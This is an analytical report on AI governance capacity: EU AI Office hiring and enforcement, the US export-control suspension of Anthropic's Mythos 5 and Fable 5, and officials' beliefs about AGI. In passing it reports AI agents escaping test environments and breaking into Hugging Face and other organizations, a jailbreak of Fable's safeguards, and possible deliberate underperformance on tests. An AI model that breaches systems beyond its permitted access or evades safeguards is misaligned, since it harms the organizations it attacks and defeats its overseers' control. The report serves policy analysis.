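In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts that it expected to fill during 2027. The notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026), says the number depends on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. Some posts are for technology specialists, but others are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so the number of recruits who can test a model may be far below 40.

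The European notice describes the technical work well enough that a frontier researcher would recognize the job. It is for people who can run evaluations, study a model's internals, get around its safeguards or assess the risk of losing control of it. CAISI, by contrast, asked for customer service experience in its advertisement.

Candidates for jobs at the AI Office must be citizens of an EU country, so the office cannot hire British, American, Indian or Chinese researchers. Candidates also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. Most European researchers who work in English will meet the language requirement easily, but an Irish engineer who speaks only English will not.

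Candidates must also pass a computer-based, multiple-choice test run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which recruits for all the EU institutions. They can apply before taking it if they fill in the AI Office's form and register in EPSO's database. When a post becomes vacant, officials search the applications for the best matches and may invite those people to take the test, attend an interview, or do both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. Someone who applied in August 2026 could hear nothing until well into 2027 and then have to take the test.

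Successful applicants become EU contract agents. Their first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it up to a total of six years.

The office had already lost candidates under similar arrangements. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer in 2025 that hiring took several months and that some applicants had taken other jobs in the meantime. Jobs advertised that year paid between $55,000 and $120,000. Even allowing for the low tax EU staff pay, this is less than AISI can offer a senior researcher with allowances included, and a small fraction of what the companies pay. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave managers little room to negotiate.

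Nationality also affects which Europeans are hired. Transformer reported that pressure to balance staff across the 27 member states had slowed recruitment and narrowed the field. Baneth doubted that any written rule required this balance and thought it was more likely an implicit political wish. An EU regulator has good reason to want staff from many member states, since its decisions affect all of them. But if a unit of 38 people already has several Germans, a manager may hesitate to hire another, even if that candidate is the best person available for testing how models deceive.

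Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, pointed out that more money would not solve the whole problem, because few AI experts are European citizens. Many of those have gone to the United States, and others prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. The office has still made some strong appointments. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, was the first member of the safety unit. The office also hired 27 technology specialists in two recruitment rounds in 2024.

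### An official in charge of the safety unit

A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. Lucilla Sioli ran it during that time while also leading the whole AI Office. The unit still published the code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025, but applicants could not know whom they would be working for.

In January 2026 the Commission gave the job to Matthieu Delescluse, a longtime EU official who had worked on telecommunications policy, mobile roaming prices and EU funding for technology and innovation. He has a doctorate in neuroscience from Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, but no direct experience of AI safety.

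There are good reasons for choosing someone like Delescluse. A3 enforces a law, and its head has to build cases that survive in court, deal with lobbyists and persuade other parts of the Commission to act against some of the richest companies in the world. Regulating roaming is useful preparation for this, because mobile operators knew far more about their networks and costs than the Commission did, and the EU still made them cut their charges. Delescluse can also rely on specialists such as Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety in the unit and came from Google in Zurich.

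The case against rests partly on recruitment. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024) that the office would struggle to attract scientists without a well-qualified scientist near the top. They were objecting to the idea of appointing an internal official to another post, lead scientific adviser, but their argument applies at least as strongly to the head of A3, who works with the unit's researchers every day.

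Delescluse may also have to choose between specialists who disagree, for example about whether a model deliberately did badly on a company's tests. His scientific training should help him follow the argument, but he has no experience running such tests.

I think the appointment is defensible for an enforcement unit, more so than for a testing laboratory, as long as the specialists stay. At least one, Wout Schellaert, has already left. He had evaluated models for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023 and joined the Commission in early 2025.

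The adviser's post also took a long time to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and it was still vacant in September 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. His appointment gave the office the outside scientist that Petropoulos and Reddel had wanted.

### How many people the office must hire each year

The length of time people stay has a large effect on how many the office must recruit. Once an organization has stopped growing,

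**headcount = hires per year × average stay in years**

Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organization, that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. To maintain that number, the office would need to hire about 27 people a year if everyone stayed six years, or about 53 if they stayed three years on average.

| Average stay | Hires a year to keep 72 staff | Hires a year to keep 112 staff | Hires a year to keep 160 staff |
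|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12 | 19 | 27 |
| 4 years | 18 | 28 | 40 |
| 3 years | 24 | 37 | 53 |
| 2 years | 36 | 56 | 80 |

The two enforcement units had 72 staff in July 2026 and would have 112 if the Commission filled all 40 new posts and nobody left. If staff stay four years on average, the office would have to hire 40 people every year, as many as it plans to hire in 2027, to maintain a staff of 160.

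Contract agents can serve at most six years, so their average tenure can reach six years only if nobody leaves early. Some will, especially since the first contract lasts only a year and AI companies are always recruiting. The three-year average is an assumption, because too few departures have become public to calculate one.

The six-year cap applies to the posts in the 2026 notice, which fall under Article 3b of the EU's rules for contract staff. Permanent officials can stay until they retire, so a workforce that includes them needs fewer recruits. If half of the 160 staff were permanent officials who stayed 15 years on average, and the other half were contract agents who stayed three, the office would have to hire about 32 people a year, about 27 of them to replace contract agents.

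The office also has to grow from 72 to 160 people between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, which means adding 22 people a year on top of replacing those who leave. With steady growth, its headcount would average 116 over those years, and it would need about 41 hires a year if people stayed six years or about 61 if they stayed three. In the ten months before enforcement began, its headcount across all six units rose by fewer than 20.

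Hiring many people at once on identical contracts also means that those contracts run out together. If 40 people start in 2027, all those who remain will reach the six-year cap in 2033. The office would lose its most experienced investigators within a year, perhaps during a court case against a company that has kept the same lawyers throughout. Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU policy at Pour Demain, wants the Commission to offer secure contracts as well as competitive salaries. Secure contracts may be easier to get, since raising pay for one unit would disrupt a pay scale that covers all the EU institutions.

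### The first requests for information

Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the office its first test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during tests of their hacking ability.

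The office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent requests for information to model providers. Sources disagree about the day. The most likely date is Monday, August 24, which Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer who represents model providers, so he may well have seen the letters. Mondaq gives Saturday, August 29, but on August 26 Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already quoted Virkkunen as saying that the requests had gone out that week.

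The office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitored a model after release. The office wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, mainly because they had not published a proper summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. Mätzler says the document was titled "Simple request for information" but was harder to answer than the title suggests. According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't reply risks a fine only after a second request.

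A paralegal can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, but assessing the company's answers about how it protects a model requires someone who understands the security of large computing systems.

In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the incidents, including how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press.

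More staff would have helped only up to a point, because Virkkunen said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A larger unit could have compared the reports sooner and noticed what was missing, but it could not have collected records that the companies never kept.

The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply. Some lawyers say it covers models on the market but not those still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the office would not enforce the rules during testing, but said they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, giving Hugging Face as an example. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. The companies already had such models on sale, so the Commission could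 instead treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment.

The lawyers have to establish when a model in testing comes under the Act, while the engineers have to work out whether a competent company would have foreseen that its agents could reach the internet and whether the test environment met a reasonable standard. The job notice describes "multidisciplinary case teams" that would do both, with operations staff to track deadlines and correspondence. Assigning five technical specialists to each of the two companies would occupy about a quarter of A3, and the rest would still have to follow every new model from Google, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers.

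On November 24, OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's requests for information, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone.

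Four months without a fine is not slow for the Commission. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It had more staff for that law than for the AI Act, and many of them had enforced competition law for years.

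So far the AI Office has used the power that requires the least work from its staff, since the companies write the answers. Evaluating a model under Article 92 would require much more. Political pressure could also deter the Commission from acting, whatever A3's engineers conclude. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price."

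### Borrowing expertise

The office can get some of the skills it lacks without hiring anyone. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The panel warns the office about systemic risks and advises it on how to evaluate models and which models should face the stricter rules. A formal warning from the panel can lead to an evaluation, and the office can ask panel members to carry one out.

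The panel has more people than A3, and many of them would probably never take a contract agent's job in Brussels. But its members are advisers, and a professor willing to review a test method may not have a month free to run the test. Someone in the office has to give the panel precise questions and turn its advice into evidence that a court will accept. Virkkunen called a meeting of the panel on October 9 to discuss the summer's incidents. By then, the first requests for information had been out for more than six weeks.

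The office can also pay outside contractors to build or run evaluations. Contractors can start sooner than a recruit who has to go through EPSO, and they can set their researchers' pay freely. But Christoph warns that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the office's own staff. Many of them already work for the developers. If the office hired a firm to evaluate a model that the firm had tested for OpenAI before its release, the firm would be checking its own work.

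Contractors can also make serious mistakes. KultureGeek reports that Claude was able to reach real organizations because Irregular, the company Anthropic used for testing, had misconfigured the test environment. The model was supposed to be in a simulation but had access to the internet. A regulator that hires such a firm needs its own engineer to check the connection before the test begins.

The Commission has begun building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models, according to a Heise report summarized in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the office, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos. With its own facilities, the office could repeat tests run by contractors or companies to see whether it got the same results. It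 would need permanent staff to run the facilities, or at least staff whose contracts last longer than it takes to learn the work.

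## Decisions at the top in Washington in 2026: the Mythos and Fable restrictions and the Super Intelligence Force

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market in a single evening, whereas the EU's AI Office began by sending companies written questions. The department had no AI law to enforce, so it used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad. The decision depended partly on the technical question of how serious a flaw in one model was, but most of the senior officials involved were financiers, lawyers or political advisers.

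### From a phone call to a shutdown

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of the same model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations but released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. CyberScoop explained that Fable 5's safeguards pass questions on subjects such as hacking and biological weapons to older, weaker models.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around those safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of every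 company's frontier models worried him.

On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required the company to get a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the license requirement the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

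The letter and the shutdown are documented, but Anthropic and the White House disagree about the hours before them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning. According to Fortune (2026), senior White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the president, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act. A source close to the company denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Both sides may be describing the same conversation, because an official who wants a flaw fixed can take an engineer's explanation that it is trivial as a refusal to fix it.

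Lutnick seems to have understood that his letter would force the models offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), which relies heavily on one unnamed US official, reports that Amodei called him that night after realizing this, and that Lutnick told him that was the goal.

### Three reasons for one order

In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In public, officials talked about the jailbreak. A single unnamed source quoted in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) gave another explanation, saying that officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

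Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked it to.

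These worries call for different remedies. Better safeguards on Fable would address the jailbreak, and removing a suspect customer from the Mythos list would address the concern about that customer. Neither remedy required Anthropic to lock out a Canadian engineer working in its own office.

The order was also hard to fit into export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company it needs a license. He cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but his order covered foreigners from all countries. He also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

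Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. But the Commerce Department has usually applied this rule to transfers of things like source code. A Fable user receives answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has warned about. According to the essay, this reply is weak because the rules exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code.

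The Commerce Department had also rescinded a better tool in May 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created an export category for model weights. On June 23, 2026, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground."

### Who took part

| Official | Post in June 2026 | Earlier career | Reported part |
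|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Head of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald | Signed the order and later withdrew it |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Hedge fund manager | Took Jassy's warning; later pressed Commerce to reopen access |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Political strategist | Pressed Commerce alongside Bessent |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Under secretary in charge of export controls | Trade lawyer | Joined the early discussions; defended the order in Congress |
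| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Lawyer and Republican Party official | Held technical meetings |
| Chris Fall | Director of CAISI | Neuroscientist and science administrator | Held technical meetings |

Accounts of who had the most influence come mainly from anonymous sources. Transformer describes a contest among people the president listened to, in which Lutnick seems to have had less influence than his signature suggests. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

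Axios also reports that Lutnick had earlier lost favor partly because he lacked a firm grasp of his own department's jurisdiction. That may have been a worse handicap than knowing little about machine learning, since he was about to stretch export law to cover a chatbot.

The White House was losing technical advisers at the same time. Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and Sriram Krishnan, another adviser from Silicon Valley, planned to leave by the end of June. Cairncross's head of policy was also leaving.

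### When the testers came in

Anthropic says that before Fable's release, the US government, AISI, several private organizations and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also says that the government explicitly approved the release.

It is much less clear what the testers contributed between the release and the order. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that the results had little apparent influence. But in July Kessler told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his own bureau had done that analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer does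 not establish that CAISI recommended the order, or that anyone read its results before Lutnick signed.

The testers had more effect on the reversal. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. The unnamed official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more changes. Tom Brown, one of its founders, went through the model's behavior under stress line by line with government specialists, and the agency heads gradually gave their approval.

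On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls altogether. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's second letter, which lists Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for this and future releases, and report malicious activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that both models returned on July 1 with extra limits meant to address the government's concerns. These limits are consistent with the official's account but don't show that CAISI in particular had asked for them.

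The testers could also have answered the central question in the dispute, whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic said the demonstration consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do as much without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in saying so, but cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

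A tester could have checked the claim quickly by giving the same code to Fable and several rival models and comparing what the models found. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard, who had prepared the technical evaluations, and who would decide whether to restore access. An informed buyer would have asked CAISI the first of these questions before sending the order.

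### The Bureau of Industry and Security

Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which applies export controls within the Commerce Department. Its AI work usually concerns hardware. It decides which foreign customers may buy advanced American chips, and it investigates smuggling. This requires engineers who understand chip specifications and agents who can trace shipments through shell companies, but not people who can jailbreak a model. Kessler's answer to Congress suggests that BIS leaves that work to CAISI.

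This division of labor is sensible if BIS has to wait for the testers' answer. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can review ordinary license applications. An "is informed" letter doesn't need their sign-off, and Kessler confirmed that the Anthropic order had no interagency review. Skipping that review is useful when a suspicious cargo is about to leave port. But in June it removed a stage at which the Energy Department, whose laboratories employ many computer scientists, might have asked how Fable compared with other models.

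BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The $179 million increase is almost 18 times what CAISI receives in annual appropriations to find out which models need restrictions. Most of what BIS enforces has nothing to do with frontier models, so the two budgets are not directly comparable.

Members of both parties doubted that money was the bureau's main problem. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why the bureau had not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen identified high-risk sectors, including chipmaking equipment. S&P Global reports that the bureau had added no new entity to its export blacklist since that month, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington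 research organization, counts as the longest gap since 2008. Diplomacy with China could explain the gap as easily as a staff shortage could.

The June order has nevertheless given BIS a new role. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out that the president's executive order on frontier AI had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing less than two weeks earlier. Yet when Lutnick announced the reversal, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary process. OpenAI had already restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners at the White House's request. The threat of BIS restrictions therefore gives companies a reason to cooperate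 with CAISI that CAISI could never have given them, but BIS can act without consulting CAISI.

### Did non-specialists decide badly?

The officials had some good reasons to act quickly. They had about a day and incomplete evidence, and the company stood to lose a great deal if they believed the flaw was serious. Bessent was worried about attacks on the financial system. The government could lift a suspension, and did so in under three weeks, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank. Senior officials also have to consider allies and competition with China, which a tester's report will not cover. Some of these considerations weighed against the order, because it also cut off allies and took a tool away from companies that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

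Experts disagreed about the order, so this was not simply a case of amateurs overruling them. According to the Post's account, the NSA, which has its own skilled hackers, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The Amazon researchers who found the jailbreak are also specialists. Other specialists thought the order was a mistake. An official without technical training could have found qualified people on either side.

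The officials had no procedure for making those people answer the same question. A technical finding went from Amazon's researchers to its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then to the Treasury secretary, and the commerce secretary issued an order a day later. Nobody had a duty to ask CAISI whether rival models had the same weakness, even though Jassy had said he was worried about all of them.

Personal distrust seems to have partly taken the place of technical judgment. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us," and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change in the company's attitude might settle the matter. The administration regarded a cybersecurity expert whom Anthropic enlisted as a "radical Democrat," which had no bearing on whether the expert was right about the jailbreak. These remarks are anonymous and may reflect the views of a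 few angry people. But they concern the company's behavior and politics, while the officials who approved the models' return had to judge the safeguards.

Public evidence suggests that advice from the government's testers influenced the reversal much more than the original order. A computer scientist in Lutnick's job might have asked for the comparison with other models without prompting. Lutnick, a financier, could have asked for it too, and a rule requiring him to get CAISI's written opinion before restricting a model would have made the question routine.

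### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, days after leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its job is to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It will consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, and it reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

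The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. If the 120 days are counted from the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, says the force will also examine how companies report breaches and hacks involving AI, and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has.

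Mint set out the careers of the force's four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. He was a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission. He was solicitor general of Virginia and worked for Republicans in the Senate.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He worked in investment banking and at a technology company, and was later Uber's chief business officer.
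- Scott Kupor runs OPM, the agency behind the Tech Force. He was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

All four have law degrees, and none has worked as an AI researcher. Clayton also has an engineering degree from 1988. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members, though the Associated Press does not mention them. If Bessent is a member, the force includes the official who initiated the June restrictions.

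Clayton's career has prepared him better than it may appear. As SEC chairman, he ran an agency that depends on accountants and economists for work that few lawyers could do themselves. The agency brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions under him, according to the official biography quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He also helped set up the cybersecurity practice at his law firm. He now oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he can get advice on hacking from experts who already work under him.

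He cannot get advice on alignment as directly. CAISI has some of the government's few specialists in that subject, but under the plan reported in October its senior officials would answer to Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, neither of whom is among the force's four leaders. The Associated Press and Mint named no technical staff in their reports on the launch. Kupor is well placed to help recruit technical staff.

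Trump's outside advisers on AI still include Sacks and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Huang knows the hardware as well as almost anyone, but Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose pace of development is in question.

Clayton has already taken a position on that pace. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," and that leading the field would make it easier for the United States to deal with the dangers. This argument is reasonable when the danger is a hostile government, because an American slowdown would not oblige China to slow down too. It is weaker when a model escapes its own developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because the first country to build such a model would also be the first exposed to that danger.

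Clayton also said that Trump had insisted on American primacy as a goal for the force. That makes a report recommending a slowdown unlikely, even if the testers advise one. The testers could have more influence on the part about breaches and hacks, where Trump has not announced a conclusion in advance.

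## What officials believe about AGI and alignment, and why some of it may be wrong

The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force already hold beliefs about AGI and alignment that will influence their report. Such beliefs also influence the generalist officials who set testing budgets, draft laws and decide whether a model stays on the market.

In this section, a belief counts as mistaken only if evidence contradicts it. An official who expects AGI in 2031 and one who expects it in 2060 cannot both be right, but serious researchers support each forecast, so for now neither official is mistaken. But an official who is certain of either date is mistaken, because nobody has enough evidence to be certain.

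### Six beliefs, sorted

| Belief | Verdict | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Developers program a model's behavior line by line | Mistaken | Developers write the training program, and most of the behavior results from the training |
| Someone can always switch off a misbehaving system | Mistaken about "always" | A company can quickly shut down a model on its own computers once it knows of a problem |
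| Alignment means political neutrality | Mistaken about the term | A politically neutral model can still deceive its users |
| AGI is only a marketing word or a hoax | Partly right about the word, wrong about the abilities | The term is vague, but government testers have measured rapid gains |
| AGI is certain by a given year | Mistaken about "certain" | Informed forecasts differ by decades |
| Experts agree that humans will lose control of AI | Mistaken | Informed estimates range from unlikely to probable |

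For most of these beliefs, nobody seems to have counted how many officials hold them. The belief that engineers program a model's behavior line by line is natural, because most software is written that way. When a payroll system goes wrong, someone can find the faulty line. A large language model is mostly a file of billions of numbers. Engineers write a program that adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text well. They then adjust the numbers further by rewarding some answers and discouraging others, without writing any line that tells the model how to answer a question about anthrax.

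*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, got a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to reproduce an article about "biolabs" from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. This would be hard to explain if developers wrote a model's behavior themselves, because Meta's engineers are unlikely to have typed the article in. The model had evidently learned it from its training text. AISI's red team also looks for gaps in safeguards by trial and error, which would be a strange method if developers could find the gaps by reading the code.

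Developers write some things by hand, such as a chatbot's standing instructions and the filters that block certain questions. But an official who thinks the whole model is written by hand will expect a company to delete a fault in an afternoon, and may assume that any bad behavior was deliberate.

The belief that a company can switch off its AI is true in the simplest case. Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users within five hours of receiving Howard Lutnick's letter in June 2026. But someone has to know there is a reason to act. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and according to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until July 20. A company also cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. By AISI's measurements, open models trail closed ones at hacking by only months, so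 a hacking ability that one company controls today may be in downloadable models within a year.

Researchers still disagree about whether a future system would resist a shutdown and succeed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked people with national security experience whether operators could detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, step in and restore safe behavior. Of those who answered, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. This suggests that few officials who follow AI closely believe an off switch will always work.

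Confusing alignment with political neutrality can lead officials to misjudge a risk. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." An official who takes alignment to mean neutrality will read this as accepting some slanted answers. In the usual technical sense, imperfect alignment also includes a system that pursues a goal its operators never gave it. The confusion is understandable in Washington, where a July 2025 executive order made ideological neutrality a condition for the language models that federal agencies buy. In Britain, DSIT ruled out bias as a subject for AISI that same year, but AISI continued to fund alignment research.

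People who call AGI a marketing word have a point. One person told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that AGI was not a useful idea for making policy, and others complained that companies bend its definition to attract investment. But the abilities can be real even if the label is vague. AISI can measure how well a model attacks a simulated network without deciding whether the model is close to AGI, so an official who rejects the term could still have good reason to pay for that test. If people who call AGI a "hoax" mean only that it is several decades away, they are taking one side of a real dispute.

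The same group's median best guess for AGI was 2032. The median respondent was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release about the survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it comes this century. That survey used a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition may explain part of the 18-year gap, and the choice of respondents probably explains some of the rest.

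Overly alarmed beliefs can start with the people who report the evidence. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%, so the median respondent thought it twice as likely not to happen. The institute's press release misreported this as 33% of respondents who "expected that scenario to occur." *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that it would happen. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, which suggests disagreement more than confidence. An official who read only the press release would be misled about what colleagues think.

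### Surveys of officials

Most researchers who survey officials about AI don't ask about AGI or alignment. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 local policymakers in 2022 and 504 in 2023, the second within six months of ChatGPT's release. The questions covered AI's likely effects on local communities and the country, and particular regulations. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, along with some benefits. Just over half felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI (the paper gives both 52% and 54%). Most supported government oversight, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys.

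British members of parliament were no more confident in their understanding of AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by YouGov, found that in June 2023 44% felt optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The 2024 election replaced about half of the House of Commons, so the survey is a poor guide to current members' views. In a survey of local government staff by ICMA, an association of city and county managers, 77% named a lack of awareness and understanding as the main obstacle to using AI.

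These answers measure how well informed officials feel, which is a poor substitute for testing what they know. An official who admits to knowing little about AI may have fewer false beliefs about it than a confident colleague.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about AGI and loss of control. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks and referrals from respondents, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The institute offered each respondent $150. About 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Based on the reported percentages, roughly 16 had worked in Congress and roughly nine in the Commerce Department, which houses both CAISI and the export control bureau.

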